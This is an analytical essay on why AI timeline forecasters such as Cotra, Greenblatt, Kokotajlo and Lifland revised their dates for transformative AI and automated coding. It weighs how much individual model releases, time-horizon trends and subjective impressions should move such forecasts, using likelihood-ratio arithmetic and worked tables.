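By 2022 Cotra had moved her median date for transformative AI (TAI) from about 2050 to about 2040, and her probability of TAI by 2036 from 15 to 35 percent. She listed seven reasons, roughly in order of importance. The first three all lowered her estimate of the compute needed for TAI, and none of the seven was the release of a particular model.

She first lowered her bar for TAI. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially scientific research. Two years later she thought a model that could automate most machine-learning research would be enough, because it would soon lead to systems that could do the other work. For example, if human researchers would need ten years to build an AI scientist, AI systems that make progress ten times as fast would need one.

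She also changed her mind about training on short tasks. Her long-horizon estimates had rested partly on the need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. She had since seen little evidence that training for this ability was taking less compute, but she now doubted that an AI working as a developer needed it, because there is plenty of code to learn from and much of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program itself. She therefore added an anchor for a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. Its effective horizon is about one second, compared with an average of 32 seconds in her old short-horizon anchor, and in her formula that difference lowers the compute estimate by 1.5 orders of magnitude (OOM).

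Inputs ranked lower among her reasons for revising the forecast. She had underestimated the FLOP that a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. The correction equals about eight years of her projected fall in compute prices, but it applies only once and leaves the rate of decline unchanged. She also expected profitable AI products to attract more research money than her trend lines allowed. The success of larger models since 2020 changed her forecast only a little, because she had already given an 80 percent chance that scaling up would work.

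Cotra calculated that raising her probability of TAI by 2036 from 15 to 35 percent triples the odds, so everything she had seen and thought of since 2020 would have to be three times as likely in a world where TAI arrives by then as in one where it doesn't. Much of that factor comes from her thinking, including a change in how she defined TAI. Someone who had watched the same models but kept the old definition would have had far less reason to raise their forecast.

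One new result even raised Cotra's threshold. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues published the scaling law that Epoch AI later used, which showed that developers had been training language models on too little text for their size. Cotra sets the model's size by comparison with the brain and then estimates how much data it needs, so the finding raised her compute estimate. A reader objected that a more efficient recipe could only shorten timelines, which is true for a forecaster who fixes the prediction error a model must reach, because the better recipe reaches it with less compute. The same experiment can therefore raise or lower R, depending on how the forecaster defined the requirement.

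### Greenblatt's two revisions

Greenblatt's forecasts are more closely tied to individual model releases. At the start of 2025, he gave a 25 percent chance that AI research and development would be fully automated by the start of 2029, and a 50 percent chance by the start of 2033. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered these to 15 and 45 percent.

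He had thought it plausible that companies would scale up reinforcement learning so successfully that METR's 50 percent time horizon would reach 8 hours by then, but it hadn't. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, faster than the long-run pace of 210 days, but the data also fitted a single jump with o3 followed by a return to normal. He now expected them to double every 170 days. Reaching an 80 percent horizon of one month by the start of 2028 would require doubling every 96 days, and he gave that a 25 percent chance.

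The rest of his calculation didn't depend on GPT-5. He thought it would take about two more years to get from a one-month horizon to fully automated research engineering, and three to eighteen months to automate the remaining research. No benchmark result in 2025 was relevant to either gap. The release changed his estimate of how fast capability was rising, and with both gaps unchanged, the early dates became very hard to reach.

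The forecast for 2033 moved less than the one for 2029 because steady progress slightly above trend made both very fast growth and a plateau soon after GPT-4 less likely. The lower chance of very fast growth mainly affects the 2029 forecast, while the lower chance of a plateau matters most for 2033.

A reader asked Greenblatt whether he was reading too much into one model, GPT-5. OpenAI might have wanted a model that was cheap to serve to many users while it kept working on stronger ones. The estimate that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 fits this explanation. If the explanation is right, GPT-5's modest lead reflects OpenAI's product choices more than how much capability an order of magnitude of compute adds. Greenblatt was partly protected against this mistake because he was judging eight months of releases, not just the latest.

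In early 2026, after another run of models, he doubled his probability of full automation by the end of 2028, which he had halved after an earlier run. Redwood Research's later post on large software tasks gives his new probability as just under 30 percent, and a footnote puts it at perhaps 26. That is almost the same as his January 2025 estimate.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both beaten his expectations, but he didn't update much on that alone, since some releases will always be above the trend. Then Opus 4.6 beat the expectations he had already raised. He also cited inputs, since he expected companies to train with much more compute in 2026, and he thought better scaffolding would get more out of existing models.

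The most unusual evidence came from the large projects he had given to AI agents. He had expected the 50 percent horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas to be about 4 times the horizon on METR's suite. He now put it at around 20 times, and thought more than 100 times was plausible. He concluded that horizons on these tasks were already growing faster than exponentially, sooner than he had expected. For anyone who thinks other kinds of work will follow, this is evidence about the shape of the capability curve, and so about R. But he found that AI systems' judgement was improving much more slowly than their general ability to work as agents, which suggests that harder kinds of work may lag far behind.

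A commenter on AI Futures Project's April update tried to separate the causes of the shift in Greenblatt's forecast. The commenter calculated that if horizons double every 125 days, a one-month horizon at 80 percent reliability would arrive in February 2029, only about six months earlier than Greenblatt's GPT-5 post implied. But Greenblatt's median for full automation had become two years earlier, moving to early 2031. Greenblatt replied that he now expected faster progress, more help from AI with research, and an earlier upward bend in horizons. By that arithmetic, the measured trend explains about a quarter of the shift, and the rest comes from his views about what happens beyond the measurements.

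### Five years from a better model

In December 2025 the AI Futures modellers published a forecast with much later dates than the one behind their *AI 2027* scenario, although AI had continued to improve. With Lifland's median settings, the old model gave January 2027 for a "superhuman coder", a stricter milestone than the Automated Coder (AC) that also requires working far faster and in many copies. The new model gave December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down the five-year difference roughly as follows.

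| What the modellers changed | Years added | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates of how horizons grow, and other parameters | 1 | Capability per unit of compute |
| Less speed-up from AI before the milestone | 2 | The model itself |
| Slower growth of compute and staff | 1 | Input rate |
| Research needs compute for experiments as well as labour | 1 | The model itself |

New data account for about 0.6 years of the five-year change in the forecast, because 80 percent time horizons had grown more slowly than Lifland's earlier settings predicted. That figure leaves out Opus 4.5's good result at the 50 percent level, which points the other way.

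The two years in the second row came largely from a mistake. The old model implied that if AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, algorithms would improve twice as fast indefinitely. It did not account for improvements getting harder to find. It also overestimated how much AI would speed up research partway to the milestone, and a bug caused about half of that excess.

Four of the five years therefore reflect how fast developers approach the threshold, and hardly any reflect where it is. This supports the view that errors in the growth rate can dominate a forecast, but the modellers found this error by examining their equations, and no record of chips or budgets would have revealed it.

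Lifland's forecast moved less than his forecasting model's, because he had distrusted the old model and had forecast a superhuman coder for 2030 when the model's forecast was December 2028. His median for AGI was 2032 in December 2024, 2031 in April 2025, 2033 in July and 2035 in November. He attributed these changes to early results from successive forecasting models, corrections to those models, higher scores than he expected on a set of AI research tasks, and METR's finding that AI had slowed developers down. He didn't mention any individual AI model release.

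Newspapers made the change look bigger than it was. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the Guardian, the Washington Post and others compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one. A forecast with a long tail of late dates has a median later than its most likely year, so part of the reported delay would have appeared even if the forecast had not changed.

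### Opus 4.6 and the required horizon

Three months later, AI Futures Project moved its dates forward again. In its April 2026 update, Kokotajlo's median for an AC went from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimate of the time horizon's doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. They cited METR's revised task suite, new results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, and a closer look at the older data. Kokotajlo also cut the 80 percent horizon that an AC requires from three years to one, "due to the impressiveness of Opus 4.6".

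The modellers didn't say how much each change contributed, but a simplified calculation gives a rough idea. It starts from an 80 percent horizon of 3.1 hours, uses a 2,000-hour working year, and leaves out AI's effect on research.

| Settings | Months to an AC, constant doubling time | Months to an AC, each doubling 10% quicker than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5-month doublings, three years required | 60 | 38 |
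| Only the requirement cut to one year | 51 | 34 |
| Only the doubling time cut to 4 months | 44 | 27 |
| Both changes | 37 | 25 |

The total saving is 23 months in one column and 13 in the other, compared with Kokotajlo's actual shift of about 18. In both columns, the faster doubling time accounts for most of the saving. Lifland's forecast is consistent with this, since it moved at least as much as Kokotajlo's although the update mentions no change to his required horizon. The comparison is imperfect because Lifland requires a much longer horizon than Kokotajlo does, and a faster trend saves more time when the required horizon is longer.

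Both of Kokotajlo's changes lowered R, because his model derives R from time horizons. If effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year, the AC is 5 OOM away in the constant-pace column before the update, 3.6 OOM with the faster trend, and 3.1 OOM with both the faster trend and the shorter requirement. A forecaster who attributed the faster trend to faster growth in effective compute would have raised g instead and reached the same date.

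New models can considerably change an estimate of the threshold if the forecaster accepts time horizons as the measure and has settled on a required horizon. Opus 4.6 also changed the required horizon by a factor of three, but that change rests on one person's impression. The model may not have been the only reason for it. In December, a commenter had told Kokotajlo that even three years was "complete overkill" for the amount of coding automation that matters most, and he had replied that he wanted to think more about it.

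### How much one release should count

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how different a release can look on a single test and on a combined index. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 62.7 percent on interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The best model had scored 0.5 percent in March and about 30 percent in July. With OpenAI's own context-management software, Astra scored 99.9 percent on the same day.

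Astra scored 167 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-5 had scored 150 thirteen months earlier, and a trend of 15 points a year predicts about 166. Astra looks about four months ahead of schedule when measured from the 161 that the AI Futures modellers used in August, but the best available score rises in steps and had fallen behind the trend just before Astra. A score on a single test follows an S-shaped curve, so it can rise from almost nothing to more than half while general capability rises by a modest amount.

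Little was known about Astra when a reader asked whether it had influenced the August forecast. The answer in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) was that it probably hadn't, because the forecasters already expect stronger models every few months.

A likelihood ratio shows why that is reasonable. Suppose a forecaster with long timelines expects the best ECI score to rise by 15 points over the next year, while one with short timelines, who thinks AI already speeds up research slightly, expects 16. Individual releases scatter around either forecaster's trend line with a standard deviation of 4 points, because companies build models of different sizes and release them at irregular times.

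If the best model a year later has gained exactly 15 points, the likelihood ratio of the short view to the long one is 0.97, which is almost no evidence. If it has gained 25 points, which is eight months of extra progress, the ratio is 1.8, and someone who started at even odds should now give the short view a 64 percent probability. Astra's gain since GPT-5 gives a ratio of about 1.02.

Even the ratio of 1.8 depends on a link between the threshold and the growth rate. If both forecasters had expected 15 points, a gain of 25 would surprise them equally and the ratio would be 1. The ratio would also be 1 if the extra gain came from an unusually large training run that either forecaster could have expected.

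A long series of releases measures the trend better. In the table, a new model comes out every month and falls exactly on the trend line of 15 points a year.

| On-trend releases | Standard error of the trend, points a year | Ratio, short to long, if both expected 15 | Ratio if the short view expected 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, after a year | 4.0 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 12 over one year | 1.9 | 1 | 0.87 |
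| 24 over two years | 0.7 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 36 over three years | 0.4 | 1 | 0.03 |

For a milestone 150 points away, the error in the trend initially adds 2.7 years of uncertainty to the date. Three years of releases reduce that to three months, but all of the added precision concerns the slope. A forecaster with the short view could respond to the apparently strong evidence against it in the last column by giving up the extra point a year and keeping the nearby threshold. Only the milestone's failure to arrive on time could then rule out that threshold. Real releases also provide less evidence than the table assumes, because companies copy one another's methods and a dozen models in a year may share the same advance.

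Two surprises in a row are stronger evidence than one only if the forecaster raised expectations after the first. If Opus 4.5 and its successor were both 10 points above the old trend line, the second adds little, because the first had already moved the frontier. Greenblatt said that he had adjusted after Opus 4.5 and that Opus 4.6 was still better than he expected. If the two surprises had separate causes and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.8, their combined ratio would be 3.2. His odds changed by a factor of about 2, which seems sensible because the surprises probably had some causes in common.

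### Observations that forecasters said would move them

In December 2025 Kokotajlo said he would shorten his timelines if horizons kept growing at the same pace or accelerated, because he thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. The trend continued, and by April he had shortened them. This was a fair test of his expectation, but it changed the estimate of R only through the relationship between horizons and compute, and did not show what horizon is required.

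He also said he would take fourfold or greater growth in AI companies' revenue in 2026 as evidence for shorter timelines, and twofold or less as evidence for longer ones. A simple extrapolation in the same post starts from revenue of about $20 billion and, at 4.1-fold growth a year, reaches $100 trillion around the end of 2031. At twofold growth it would take until about 2038. A year of revenue data can help forecasters choose between those rates, but it doesn't show whether $100 trillion is the right endpoint.

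A clear upward bend in METR's trend would be much more informative. In the comments on the April update, AI Futures Project called this an obvious reason to move to much shorter timelines. It would limit R even for forecasters who disagree about the required horizon, but METR's current suite can't measure tasks long enough to show it. A reliable series of uplift measurements would also be evidence about the threshold. Kokotajlo said he would at least refit his parameters to such a series, and the August update refit them to the rough figures available.

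He also wanted to know how a model's performance improves with more time on a task, whether newer models use extra time better, and how far they remain from people in this respect. He thought the answer could change his view considerably in either direction. People keep making progress on a hard problem when they have more days to work on it. If AI agents began to do the same, the length of a task would no longer be much of an obstacle, and tests on tasks of moderate length could show this. The comparison with people also sets a required level that doesn't depend on a forecaster's guess.

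The group also grades the *AI 2027* scenario against real events. In April it estimated that events were moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's speed. In August, after dropping some older predictions from the comparison, it estimated 70 to 90 percent. At 75 percent, the AC would arrive in mid-2027. But the scenario contains an assumption about how capable an AC has to be, and grading the early predictions tests only the speed of progress towards that point, not the assumption. An equally accurate account of the past year that placed the AC five years later would get the same grade and imply a much later date.

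Nobody in the group has named an observation that would settle its internal disagreement. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model and see the same data, yet their medians for an AC were a little over two years apart before the April update and two years apart after it. In August a reader asked which milestones would bring them together. Lifland agreed that it was "somewhat concerning" that the gap in years had stayed about the same, and another reply said the group should discuss it more, but neither reply suggested a milestone. If new models were strong evidence about the source of Kokotajlo and Lifland's disagreement, a year and a half of releases should have narrowed the gap.

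### Impressions as evidence about the required level

Kokotajlo's change to the required horizon is still defensible. A time horizon measures performance on tidy software tasks, and the horizon required for an AC depends on how that performance relates to work at a real company. METR's chart doesn't show this relationship, but people who use a model every day can see some of it. If a model with a horizon of several hours handles projects that seemed to need a horizon of weeks, the horizon needed to replace programmers is probably shorter than they thought. Greenblatt checked this more deliberately in his trials with large projects.

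Kokotajlo's cut to the requirement is justified if Opus 4.6 impressed him by doing more than its time horizon suggested. Its score on METR's tasks had already moved his forecast, so if that score was also what impressed him, the cut counts the same evidence twice. The April update doesn't say why the model impressed him.

A user's impression of a new model is also usually favourable, whether the threshold is near or far, because almost every new model is better than the last. If a user would be impressed 90 percent of the time when the threshold is near and 75 percent of the time when it is far, being impressed has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. A disappointing release would be stronger evidence, with a ratio of 0.4. An outsider can't work out these percentages for Kokotajlo. A reader inferred that the group's forecasts were fairly sensitive to how impressive new models were, and only slightly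 sensitive to the opinions of people inside AI companies. The group confirmed this but gave no numbers.

Forecasters know that their impressions are unreliable. In 2022 Cotra wrote that she felt reluctant to make large revisions, because they would make her earlier views look unreasonable, and felt drawn towards short timelines because most of her friends held them. Greenblatt wrote that he had moved towards longer timelines over the previous week just by thinking more. After the August update, a reader put more trust in a survey that found no growth in public attention to AI than in the forecasters' impression that attention had grown. One of the forecasters agreed that people with no other information should do the same, "because subjective impressions are biased", but thought that someone who had independently noticed the change could give that impression some weight.

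An impression is easier to check when the forecaster has written down a number in advance. Greenblatt had published a guess that AI horizons on large software tasks were only 4 times those on METR's suite. When he raised that figure to 20, readers could see that he thought he had been wrong by a factor of about five. He has asked other forecasters to make their predictions checkable too. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he gave Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 about a 6 percent chance of coming true. He credited the company for making a prediction, but wished it had also said what should happen before then. His own forecast does include an earlier step: by the end of 2026, he expects AI to have a 50 percent horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas.
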